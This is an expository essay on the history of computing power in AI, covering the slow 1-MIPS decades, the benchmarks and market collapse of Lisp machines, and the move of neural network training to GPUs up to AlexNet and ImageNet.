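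Cheaper chips account for only part of this. Moravec estimated that the computing a dollar could buy doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The research group AI Impacts, quoted by Epoch AI, gives a slower long-run rate for ordinary processors, with a doubling every 2.3 years, or growth of about 35% a year. For AI chips, Epoch AI found that the computing a dollar could buy grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with most of the growth after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One of those chips, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the peak performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much peak performance, though real programs get less than the peak.

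Before 2010, training compute grew only slightly faster than a fixed budget would have allowed. Since 2020 it has grown 5-fold a year, while the computing per dollar of AI chips has recently grown only about 1.5-fold a year, so developers have had to increase their spending more than 3-fold a year to make up the difference. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. AI researchers in Moravec's flat decades spread their money over more and more small machines, whereas today's developers use huge numbers of chips for a single program.

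### Rival explanations for the slow decades

Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves a problem by trying combinations of steps, each added step multiplies the number of combinations. He wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

Suppose a theorem prover has ten options at each step. A machine that can try a million sequences will cover every proof of up to six steps, and one that is 1,000 times faster will cover only those of up to nine. Lighthill was right about such a program. Now suppose a programmer finds a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that discards eight of the ten options without ever discarding the right one. The slow machine can then search about 20 steps deep and the fast one about 30. To match the new program on the slow machine, the old one would need to try 10²⁰ sequences,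 so the heuristic's compute-equivalent gain there is 10²⁰ / 10⁶ = 10¹⁴. On the fast machine the gain is 10³⁰ / 10⁹ = 10²¹. Because of this combinatorial explosion, faster hardware is nearly useless to a program without good heuristics, and a good heuristic yields a larger gain on faster hardware.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that reducing it was the whole purpose of heuristics. He also said that chess programs usually erred because they hadn't examined a line of play, not because they had misjudged a final position. That was a fairly good reason to want a faster computer, which could examine more lines.

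McCarthy's explanation had not changed since his 1976 reply to Moravec. In 2007 he still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". This is hard to test, because he could blame any failure on a slow machine on programmers lacking the right idea, and he counted success through heavy computation as a sign of poor understanding too. His predictions about particular games are easier to check. He was certain that a successful Go program would need the ability to split a position into separate problems. AlphaGo succeeded without anybody programming that ability into it, although its neural networks may have learned something similar. Epoch AI estimates that training the version that played in early 2016 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take a 1-MIPS computer around 60 million years. A cleverer program might need far less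 computation, so McCarthy could still be right that the old computers were fast enough, but his view is a poor account of how researchers actually succeeded.

Missing knowledge is a better-supported explanation. Lighthill noticed that programs succeeded when their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. According to McCarthy, the 1974 program MYCIN diagnosed blood infections better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users respected its limits. It had rules about bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but no concept of a patient, a doctor or death. These programs date from the 1-MIPS years, so slow hardware did not prevent success where experts could write down what a program needed to know. Nobody managed to write down the knowledge needed for seeing,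 hearing or common sense. McCarthy thought researchers had to find better ways to represent knowledge inside a computer before programs could acquire it automatically. In speech and character recognition, learning from examples avoided much of that problem.

Early researchers had few machine-readable examples for programs to learn from, partly because of the hardware. At the 8,000 bytes per second of a digital telephone line, 100 hours of speech take up nearly 3 gigabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a typical 1-MIPS computer. A program could have read the recordings from tape a little at a time, but each pass would have been very slow. Such a project would have needed both data and computing power, so it's hard to say which it lacked. Lighthill conceded that limited computer power was one reason why robots of his day could deal only with a few blocks on a table.

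### What a correlation over time can establish

Almost everything relevant to AI has grown since the 1950s, including the number of researchers, the amount of data and the range of known methods. In the data that Sevilla and colleagues collected for 1952 to 2010, a system's publication date alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. Anything else that rose steadily over the same years would track AI's progress about as well as compute does. The 1-MIPS decades are more informative because methods kept developing while machines got no faster, and results in vision and speech remained poor until speed increased. If computing power hardly mattered, that timing and the exception of chess would both have to be coincidences.

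Some of the link between slow computers and slow progress may exist because slow progress also led to slow computers. Disappointing results led governments to spend less on AI, which left researchers with weaker machines. When Lighthill wrote his survey, AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for a PDP-10 like the ones their American colleagues used. An overview of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that followed among British academics and funders and lasted almost a decade.

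A correlation also can't show how much each improvement contributed when several arrived together. Compared with the speech programs Lighthill described, Sphinx II had a machine roughly 100 times as fast, word detectors learned from data, and hundreds of hours of recordings. Moravec's record has no results for the older programs on the 1992 hardware or for Sphinx II on a PDP-10, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have come from the faster machine alone.

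## Why Lisp machines lost to ordinary computers

Lisp machines allow a more direct comparison than Moravec's record does, because programmers timed the same Lisp programs on them and on ordinary computers.

The Lisp machine project began at MIT's AI laboratory, where fifteen researchers shared one computer. Richard Greenblatt, Jack Holloway and Tom Knight had a prototype by 1974, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. Other laboratories soon wanted Lisp machines, and in 1980 people from the project founded two companies to sell them, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

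### What Lisp demands of a computer

In languages like Fortran, each variable has a fixed type, such as whole number. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can therefore choose the right kind of addition in advance. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list the next, so Lisp systems attach a tag to each value, a few bits that record its type, and check the tags before each operation while the program runs.

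Lisp programs also constantly create and abandon lists. The system must reclaim the memory that abandoned data occupy, a process called garbage collection. To do this, it must distinguish pointers, which give the address of other data, from plain numbers. NASA's Ragharan and Galant (1992), in *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, explain that tag bits supply this information on a Lisp machine. Ordinary computers have to imitate the tags in software, which takes extra time.

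### One addition on two machines

David Moon, who helped design the Symbolics 3600 family, described in *Symbolics Architecture* (1987) how these machines add two numbers, such as 5 and 7. Each number occupies 32 bits of a 36-bit word, which leaves room for a tag that shows its type. In a single cycle of about 200 billionths of a second, one circuit fetches the two numbers, another adds them and checks that the result isn't too large, and a third checks the tags. An optional circuit starts adding the same bits as if they were numbers with fractional parts, in case they are. Here both tags show whole numbers, so the machine keeps the 12. If either tag showed something else, the machine would discard the 12 and switch to a slower routine. Checking the tags takes no extra time because it happens during the addition.

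A conventional processor carries out these steps one after another. It isolates the first number's tag, compares it with the code for whole numbers and jumps to another routine if they differ. It then does the same for the second number, adds the two and checks the size of the result. Steenkiste and Hennessy, in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* (1986), measured a Lisp system that handled all this with a general-purpose procedure. A checked addition took 59 cycles, compared with 1 for the addition alone.

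Compiler writers found efficient ways to handle type tags on ordinary computers. Lucid sold a Lisp for these computers in which every list cell began at an address divisible by eight. The last three bits of each address were therefore always zero, so Lucid used them for tags. Whole numbers needed only the last two bits, so the system in effect stored each number multiplied by four. It stored 5 as 20 and 7 as 28, and the processor's normal addition gave 48, the stored form of 12, with no need to remove the tags first or restore them afterwards. Sun's SPARC processor had addition instructions that also checked the last two bits, so a general-purpose chip could offer one of the Lisp machine's main advantages with very little extra circuitry.

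### The time that special hardware could save

Steenkiste and Hennessy ran eleven Lisp programs on a simulation of MIPS-X, a simple conventional processor. The programs spent 11.4% of their time checking tags and about 22% on all work with tags, including attaching and removing them. If special hardware had eliminated all the work with tags, the programs would have run at most 1.28 times as fast.

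However, that system did not check types in list operations, and adding those checks would have made the programs take 14.6% longer. Hardware that also removed this extra work would have made the fully checked programs up to 1.47 times as fast. The speedup could be much larger for programs full of arithmetic. TAK, a small test program, ran 6.3 times as fast when the researchers replaced checked arithmetic with unchecked arithmetic. As a compromise for ordinary processors, they suggested testing quickly for whole numbers first and calling the slow general procedure only when that test failed.

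Lisp machines also saved time on procedure calls, which took up about a quarter of the running time on MIPS-X. The Symbolics machines did this by keeping the data for recent calls in a small, fast memory. To show the combined effect, Moon compared three computers with equal cycle times on BOYER, a theorem-proving test. The Symbolics 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as a Motorola 68020 running Lucid's Lisp. It was 3.9 times as fast as a VAX running one version of Lisp but only 1.75 times as fast when the VAX ran another, a difference of 2.2 times due to the Lisp system alone. The 3640 ran with full error checking, which was turned off on the other computers. But Moon had slowed the 68020's results to match the 3640's cycle time. At the 68020's real speed, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast. Moon warned readers not to take the figures very seriously.

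### Timings from 1987 and 1992

TAK and BOYER are two of the tests in Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*, which reports on a Stanford study that ran from 1981 to 1984. TAK mostly calls procedures and does arithmetic on small numbers, while BOYER rearranges lists of symbols. The table gives times in seconds from *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal GigaMos Systems file from December 1987. GigaMos had bought what remained of LMI that June and was developing a new Lisp machine, the K.

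| Computer | Type | TAK | BOYER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 | Lisp machine | 0.60 | 11.99 |
| Symbolics 3600 with instruction-fetch unit | Lisp machine | 0.43 | 9.40 |
| Texas Instruments TI II | Lisp machine | 0.254 | 6.03 |
| Sun 3/260 | Ordinary workstation | 0.24 | 6.58 |
| Sun 4/260 | Ordinary workstation | 0.08 | 3.40 |
| GigaMos K | Lisp machine in development | 0.032 | 1.764 |

The Suns had an advantage because, according to a note in the file, they ran highly optimised code with full declarations, meaning that programmers had told the compiler the types in advance. GigaMos expected the Suns to take several times as long as the TI II under the same conditions. It had Lisp machines to sell and gave no measurements to support this, but the prediction is plausible for TAK. If checking slowed the Sun 4/260 by the factor of 6.3 found on MIPS-X, it would need about 0.5 seconds,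 twice as long as the TI II and slightly less than the basic 3600. This is only a rough guide, because the factor comes from a different chip and Lisp system.

The objection is much weaker for BOYER. Ragharan and Galant found that declarations made no difference to it, because it works only with symbols and lists. The Sun 4/260 ran it 3.5 times as fast as the basic 3600, and declarations probably explain little of that lead, though other optimisations may have helped. The K ran BOYER almost twice as fast as the Sun 4/260, so Lisp machine designers were still finding ways to make their hardware faster.

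In their own tests, Ragharan and Galant avoided the problem of type declarations by running generic programs without them. They left every compiler on its default settings. The results are elapsed times in seconds.

| Program | Main work | Symbolics 3675 | Sun-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer | Lists of symbols | 31.0 | 7.54 |
| Browse | Searching and matching patterns | 18.52 | 6.24 |
| Traverse | Following pointers | 40.05 | 32.12 |
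| Linpack | Solving equations | 138 | 398 |
| AutoClass | Classifying star spectra | 48 | 168 |

The ordinary computer was faster at handling lists, the work most closely associated with Lisp, while the Lisp machine was faster at arithmetic. Software partly explains this odd result. The Sun ran Allegro Common Lisp, which stored each number separately in memory and passed a pointer to it, whereas the Symbolics machine kept the number and its tag in one word. On another ordinary computer, a DEC 8800, declarations and more memory cut Linpack's time from 657 seconds to 81. Declarations did not help AutoClass, the only real application in the table, but an Ada version took 36 seconds on a conventional MIPS computer, less time than the Lisp version took on the Symbolics machine. Users with a lot of arithmetic to do could therefore get their speed on ordinary computers by abandoning Lisp.

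Ragharan and Galant warned against ranking the machines by these times, because memory size and compilers affected the results so much. Moon objected more broadly that Gabriel's tests used the Lisp of about 1970 and left out newer features such as object-oriented programming. The tests also didn't measure how well a machine found errors or how much time it saved programmers, which were major reasons to buy a Lisp machine.

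### The market's rise and collapse

LMI charged about $100,000 for each of its first machines and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Sales then rose quickly. Phillips puts the 1986 market for Lisp machines at $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58%, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of its main product, the 3600.

Symbolics' revenue fell from 1987, and it lost money until 1989. Over six years the price of its machines dropped from $140,000 to $40,000. According to Phillips, Symbolics still offered a much better system than Sun did, at about twice the price. Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, put further pressure on prices but stopped making them in 1991.

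Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, wrote in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that Lisp on ordinary workstations had become "good enough for most purposes". Intel, Motorola and IBM kept supplying those workstations with faster and cheaper chips, and the workstations could also run a growing collection of Unix software. Symbolics hoped that other companies would write applications for its machines, but only ICAD, a design-software firm, ever sold one that ran on nothing else. Weinreb also blamed quarrels among managers, poor marketing and a corporate culture in which anyone who doubted the value of special Lisp hardware "just didn't get it". In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need.

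### Competition, disappointment and funding cuts

Two other problems reduced demand. Many customers had bought Lisp machines to build expert systems, programs that apply an expert's if-then rules. Some worked well. American Express used one on Symbolics machines to help detect fraud, and Phillips reports an annual return on the investment of 45–67%. But most customers struggled to enter the necessary knowledge and connect the programs to their other systems. The AI market reached about $400 million by 1990, far below the $2 billion to $12 billion forecast in 1986. Grants from DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for many of Symbolics' machines, but the agency cut its AI funding in the late 1980s.

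The timing suggests that competition from workstations caused much of the early damage. LMI went bankrupt and Symbolics' revenue first fell in 1987, while Weinreb dates the reaction against expert systems to about 1988. This isn't conclusive, because disappointed customers may have stopped ordering before the press noticed. LMI had also been unprofitable since 1980, and Phillips thinks that by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

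The experience of the expert-system companies also suggests that Lisp machines declined because of competition. Phillips found that firms that used standard languages from the start or switched early, such as Neuron Data, did better than those that stayed with Lisp. If customers had just lost interest in AI, both groups should have suffered about equally. Some of the demand evidently moved to ordinary computers. The loss of faith in expert systems and the funding cuts probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline.

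Judging by the few available figures, faster chips and better Lisp compilers were about equally important. Moving from the Sun 3/260 to the Sun 4/260 made BOYER 1.9 times as fast, while Moon's two Lisp systems differed by a factor of 2.2 on the same VAX. The gains also combined easily. Lucid wrote almost all of its system in Lisp, so adapting it to a new processor meant rewriting only the parts specific to that processor and its operating system. One improvement to the compiler could therefore benefit every later chip. The two gains would have been enough to defeat the Lisp machine even if neither had increased the other.

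### How ordinary chips erode a specialised lead

A specialised processor starts with an advantage in speed, but ordinary processors keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, analyse how long such an advantage lasts. If the specialised chip stays the same,

years until the lead disappears = log₂(lead) × years for ordinary chips to double in speed

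A fivefold lead in speed equals about 2.3 doublings. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, the lead disappears in 2.3 × 1.5, or about three and a half years. The faster machine does more work in the meantime, so an owner who kept upgrading to the latest ordinary chip would catch up in total work after almost six years.

Moon's figures put the Lisp machine's lead over the 68020 at a factor of 2.1, much less than fivefold. If conventional computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would close that gap in about 19 months. They would close the 1.28 advantage that Steenkiste and Hennessy's figures allow for free tag handling in about six. Symbolics could bring out new models, but Moon expected conventional hardware to stay "a couple of years ahead" because its larger market paid for faster development. At the same doubling rate, two years of improvement is a factor of 2.5, more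 than enough to cancel an advantage of 2.1.

The size of the market matters because every new chip has a large design cost, however many copies the company sells. Ordinary chips benefited from what Thompson and Spanuth call a virtuous cycle, in which better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) explains that their model of when specialisation is worthwhile also takes account of the number of chips sold, the expected speed-up and the rate at which ordinary processors improve. In the results given in Andrews's lecture slides, *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, when ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, a specialised chip that is 100 times as fast has to sell about 83,000 copies to be worthwhile, and one that is twice as fast has to sell about a million. Design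 costs were different in the 1980s, so these thresholds don't apply directly to Symbolics, but they show why a company with a small speed advantage and a few thousand sales was in a weak position.

### What later favoured specialised chips

Ordinary processors eventually began improving more slowly. According to Hennessy (2019), their performance had grown about 1.4-fold a year for more than forty years. For much of that time, smaller transistors also used less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. When that relationship broke down, power became the main limit on speed. Thompson and Spanuth report that performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but less than 10% a year after 2008. Ordinary chips would take about four years to close a fivefold lead at 48% a year and about 17 years at 10%. According to Andrews, when ordinary chips improve by only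 8% a year, the number of sales needed to justify a specialized chip that is 100 times as fast falls to about 15,000.

Slower competition helps specialised hardware only if specialisation gives a worthwhile speed-up. Thompson and Spanuth say it best suits computations that can run many calculations in parallel, follow a stable and regular pattern, need few trips to memory and tolerate low numerical precision. Neural networks, which now run on GPUs and on chips such as Google's, meet these conditions fairly well.

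In Steenkiste and Hennessy's tests of Lisp programs, about one instruction in twelve was a jump into or out of a procedure, and about two in five moved data to or from memory. Even with today's slower progress in ordinary chips, a specialised processor for such programs would have only a modest lead. If ordinary chips improved by 10% a year, they would take about eight years to close Moon's 2.1-fold advantage. That might be long enough to keep a company in business, but it would do little to transform AI.

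### Other specialised AI projects

The Connection Machine was a supercomputer that divided work among thousands of simple processors. Danny Hillis, from the same MIT laboratory, founded Thinking Machines to build it, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Parallel computing survived, and Thompson and Spanuth note that supercomputer users gradually moved from specialised chips to huge numbers of ordinary ones, much as Lisp programmers had moved to workstations. However, Phillips reports only that the makers of such computers had "major problems", which is too vague to show that cheaper chips caused Thinking Machines to fail.

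Japan's Fifth Generation project, a joint effort by government, industry and universities, began in 1981 and aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Its plans included special computers for programs based on formal logic. It missed its main goals. The explanations Phillips collected are excessive expectations, difficulty in setting up a new kind of research centre and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. A project can evidently fail for such reasons before competition from ordinary chips matters, so this failure adds little support to the economic explanation for why Lisp machines lost.

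The Lisp machine companies provide better evidence because customers could compare their products directly with workstations. But there were only a few companies, and they shared customers, designs and often former colleagues, so they amount to little more than one case. Nobody can test whether the outcome would have been different without the funding cuts or with better managers at Symbolics.

Workstations replaced Lisp machines partly because they were faster, so the failure of Lisp machines doesn't show that hardware was unimportant to AI. But it is evidence against the idea that symbolic AI needed only suitable hardware. Lisp machines provided that hardware, and workstations were soon faster and cheaper, but people still had to write down experts' knowledge by hand.

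## Neural networks move to graphics processors

Lisp machines failed partly because special hardware could speed up so little of the work in Lisp programs. It can speed up far more of the work in training a neural network, because most of that work is a single operation, matrix multiplication. By 2004, shops were already selling cheap graphics processors for video games that could do this operation quickly.

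### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

Each output of a layer starts as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2. The layer's weights form a matrix W, with one row per output, and a batch of training examples forms a matrix X, with one column per example. The matrix product WX contains every weighted sum for every example. The layer then applies its simple function to each entry.

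Training also requires knowing how each weight affects the error. Backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, works this out one layer at a time, starting from the last. Let D be a matrix that records how fast the error changes with each weighted sum. Two more multiplications complete the layer:

D × Xᵀ = the effect of each weight on the error

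Wᵀ × D = the effect of each of the layer's inputs on the error

The raised T means rows and columns are swapped. The layer below needs the second result to calculate its own D. Training therefore takes one multiplication forwards and two backwards, which is why the rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per weight to run a network on an example and 6 to train on it.

Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A programmer can turn this into matrix multiplication too, by copying each patch of the image into its own column of a matrix.

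### The limit set by memory

Suppose a program performs F operations and moves B bytes between memory and the processor. The arithmetic takes at least F / peak speed, and the data transfer takes at least B / bandwidth. Even if the chip does both at once, it can't finish before the slower of the two. Dividing F by the longer time gives the ceiling introduced earlier, which is the smaller of peak speed and bandwidth × F / B. The ratio F / B is the arithmetic intensity.

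When a chip multiplies two n-by-n matrices, each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications and about n additions, so F is about 2n³. The chip must read two matrices and write one, so at 4 bytes per number, B = 12n². The intensity is therefore 2n³ / 12n² = n/6 operations per byte. Adding the same matrices element by element moves as many bytes but takes only n² operations, so its intensity is 1/12 at any size.

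The hypothetical chip from earlier, with a peak of 1,000 billion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 100 billion bytes per second, needs 10 operations per byte to reach its peak. Multiplying matrices only 60 numbers wide provides that. The element-by-element addition can't exceed about 8 billion FLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak. The figure of n/6 is a best case because it assumes that each number moves between memory and the chip only once. Programmers get close to it by cutting large matrices into blocks and reusing each block while it is in the small, fast memory on the chip.

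Processing examples in batches helps for the same reason. With one example at a time, the chip fetches each 4-byte weight for a single multiplication and addition, an intensity of 1/2 operation per byte. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs reaches about 60 operations per byte if it processes 128 examples together.

Graphics processors suit this work because drawing a picture also takes a huge number of small, independent calculations. A game runs the same short program, called a pixel shader, for every pixel, and the program for one pixel can't use the result for a neighbouring one, so the GPU can calculate many pixels at once and in any order. The entries of a matrix product are also independent of each other, since each depends on only one row and one column.

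In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard ruled out several other learning methods because those methods needed too much access to memory. These included decision trees and support vector machines, a popular way of classifying data at the time.

### The first attempts, 2004 to 2006

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a small network that searched images for text. Graphics cards could then only draw, so Oh and Jung set up the network's matrix multiplication as a drawing task. They stored the two matrices as textures, the pictures that games paste onto surfaces, and had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. The colour value of each pixel was one entry of the product.

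The card was about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Preparing the textures took most of its time, 0.469 of the 0.53 time units. The arithmetic alone was about 190 times as fast. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network they had already trained.

Steinkraus and colleagues did train a neural network, on images of handwritten digits, but the gain was much smaller. With 1,000 neurons in the middle layer, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4. Intel's tuned mathematics library made the Pentium itself 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the tuned program. A rival card from ATI was 7 times as fast as the basic program, but it rounded numbers too coarsely for the tiny changes that training makes to weights, and the trained network made about twice as many errors. Steinkraus and colleagues also updated the weights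 after every example, which kept the arithmetic intensity low and probably explains part of the disappointing result.

*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) introduced a method of copying image patches into a matrix. With a good library, this made convolutional networks run 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original program on an ordinary processor, while a GPU made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without new hardware.

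### CUDA and the large speed-ups

In late 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a set of tools that let programmers write ordinary calculations for a GPU without expressing them as graphics operations. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that investors received it poorly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and wasn't thinking specifically about neural networks. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

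In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that a GPU could train large deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data, up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. Training one with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, another method of learning from unlabelled data, the GPU was 5 to 15 times as fast.

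In the same year Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, wrote a convolutional network in CUDA for a course. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (2009), he found that the convolutions, which took up 90% of the training time, ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a desktop processor. He trimmed the convolutional layer's output from 33 by 33 to 32 by 32 because GPUs handle that size better.

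In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, used graphics cards to train large neural networks with plain backpropagation and no convolutions. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* reported a record error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The networks had many layers and many neurons, and the group trained them with many artificially distorted copies of the training images. They considered it "next to impossible" to train such big networks on ordinary processors.

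This result showed that many researchers had been wrong to conclude from earlier failures that a deep network could not learn from random starting weights. They had blamed the algorithm for failures caused by too little computing power and too few examples.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved on to deep convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). They achieved the best published results on three benchmarks, including an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, gives the GPU speed-up as 60-fold. The network, later nicknamed DanNet, won four image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012. In one, on traffic signs, its error rate was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people.

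### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest in 2012. Contestants' programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled examples and had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A program could name five classes for each photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

Their network, AlexNet, had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards and went through the images about 90 times. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the neurons on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

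The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still low enough to have won easily.

The team measured several of the ingredients separately.

| Ingredient | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units | A smaller test network reached the same training error six times as fast |
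| Dropout | Prevented substantial overfitting, but roughly doubled the training steps |
| A larger network across two GPUs | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower than with a smaller network on one |
| Rescaling neurons' outputs against their neighbours' | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping regions when summarising outputs | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Averaging five networks | Top-5 error down from 18.2% to 16.4% |
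| Adding two networks trained first on all 15 million ImageNet pictures | Top-5 error down from 16.4% to 15.3% |

A rectified unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older functions flatten out for large inputs, which slows learning. On the small test, switching to rectified units sped up training as much as a machine about six times faster would have, a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. If that gain carried over to the full network, AlexNet would have needed about a month to train with the older functions.

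Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in a layer at each training step, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. This helps only if the network is big enough to overfit, that is, to memorise its examples instead of learning general patterns. On a computer that could train only a small network on 1.2 million photographs, dropout would have had less overfitting to prevent and would still have doubled the number of training steps. Faster hardware therefore made dropout more valuable in that setting.

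Krizhevsky's convolution code doesn't appear in the table because it changed only how long the results took to compute. It's hard to say whether to credit its speed to hardware or software, since the program was useless without a GPU and GPUs were no help to neural networks until somebody wrote such a program.

### The contribution of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She and her student Jia Deng first planned to have undergraduates choose and label its pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years.

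Without deep networks, a million labelled pictures were evidently not enough to produce a jump in accuracy. The contest's winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, and the second barely improved on the first. On the 2010 test pictures, the top-5 error was 28.2% for that year's winner, 25.7% for the best result published before AlexNet, and 17.0% for AlexNet.

Deep networks also needed large datasets. AlexNet, which had 60 million weights, overfitted badly even with 1.2 million pictures, until its designers added dropout and trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of them. Earlier collections of labelled pictures typically held tens of thousands, which a network of that size would have memorised far more easily.

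### GPUs without the methods

In Krizhevsky's 2009 course project, a GPU achieved little with a simple network. The network had one convolutional layer and used the older kind of neuron. Training finished in about 20 minutes, so extra speed would not have helped much. The network classified 58% of its test pictures correctly, compared with about 65% for his best result with other methods. Another network, with 10,000 neurons but no convolutions, managed about 50%.

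His pictures almost certainly came from CIFAR-10, a dataset on which Cireşan and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy less than two years later. Both programs ran on GPUs, so deeper networks and better training probably explain much of the difference, although newer cards and longer runs may have helped.

Google used about 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores to train a network with more than a billion weights on unlabelled pictures from YouTube. Some of its neurons learned to respond to faces or cats. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million and the cost of the GPU system at about $20,000.

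In the original network, each neuron applied its own weights to its own patch of the picture, so the calculation didn't form large matrix products. The first GPU program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than 1,000 billion. Coates and colleagues then made blocks of neurons share the same patch, which turned the work into ordinary matrix products, and the three main calculations reached 702 to 885 billion FLOP/s. The cards also had to exchange data quickly, because a GPU needed only milliseconds to process a picture, while copying a network with 250 million weights over ordinary office networking would have taken at least 8 seconds. The team therefore used the faster connections found in supercomputers.

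With 16 machines, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days. It did worse than the one with 1.8 billion. Its best neuron for detecting faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and for cats the figure fell from 73.0% to 69.4%. Guessing would have scored 64.7%. The researchers suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

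### The methods without GPUs

In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), Dean, Corrado and colleagues at Google showed that large networks could be trained without GPUs, by spreading the work over thousands of ordinary processor cores. Several copies of the network trained on different examples and sent their changes to shared servers without waiting for one another. A speech network trained this way reached the same accuracy as on a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. They also trained an image network with 1.7 billion weights, too large for any GPU of the time. Its accuracy on ImageNet's full set of 21,000 classes was a relative improvement of more than 60% over the previous best.

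A rich company could probably have trained something like AlexNet in 2012 without a GPU. Most university groups could not have afforded to, and a university group won the contest. The GPU's main contribution may have been to let many more people try training such networks.

Money would have been a much bigger obstacle in the 1990s. According to LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), the workstations that researchers typically used then could do about 10 million FLOP/s. Coates and colleagues measured about 1.2 trillion FLOP/s on an overclocked GTX 580. Even if AlexNet's program reached only a tenth of that speed on each card, its five or six days of training would have taken such a workstation more than 300 years. Rectified units and dropout could not have closed that gap, and nobody in the 1990s had a million labelled photographs.

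### Rival explanations of the long delay

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, writes that neural networks lost favour in the mid-1990s because computers were too slow, few applications had large labelled datasets, every group had to build its own software, and many institutions were reluctant to release code. He attributes the revival to better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and free software libraries. The Toronto team released its code, and LeCun writes that almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks within two years.

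His emphasis on software is plausible because most computer vision researchers had ignored convolutional networks even when they were setting records in tasks such as pedestrian detection.

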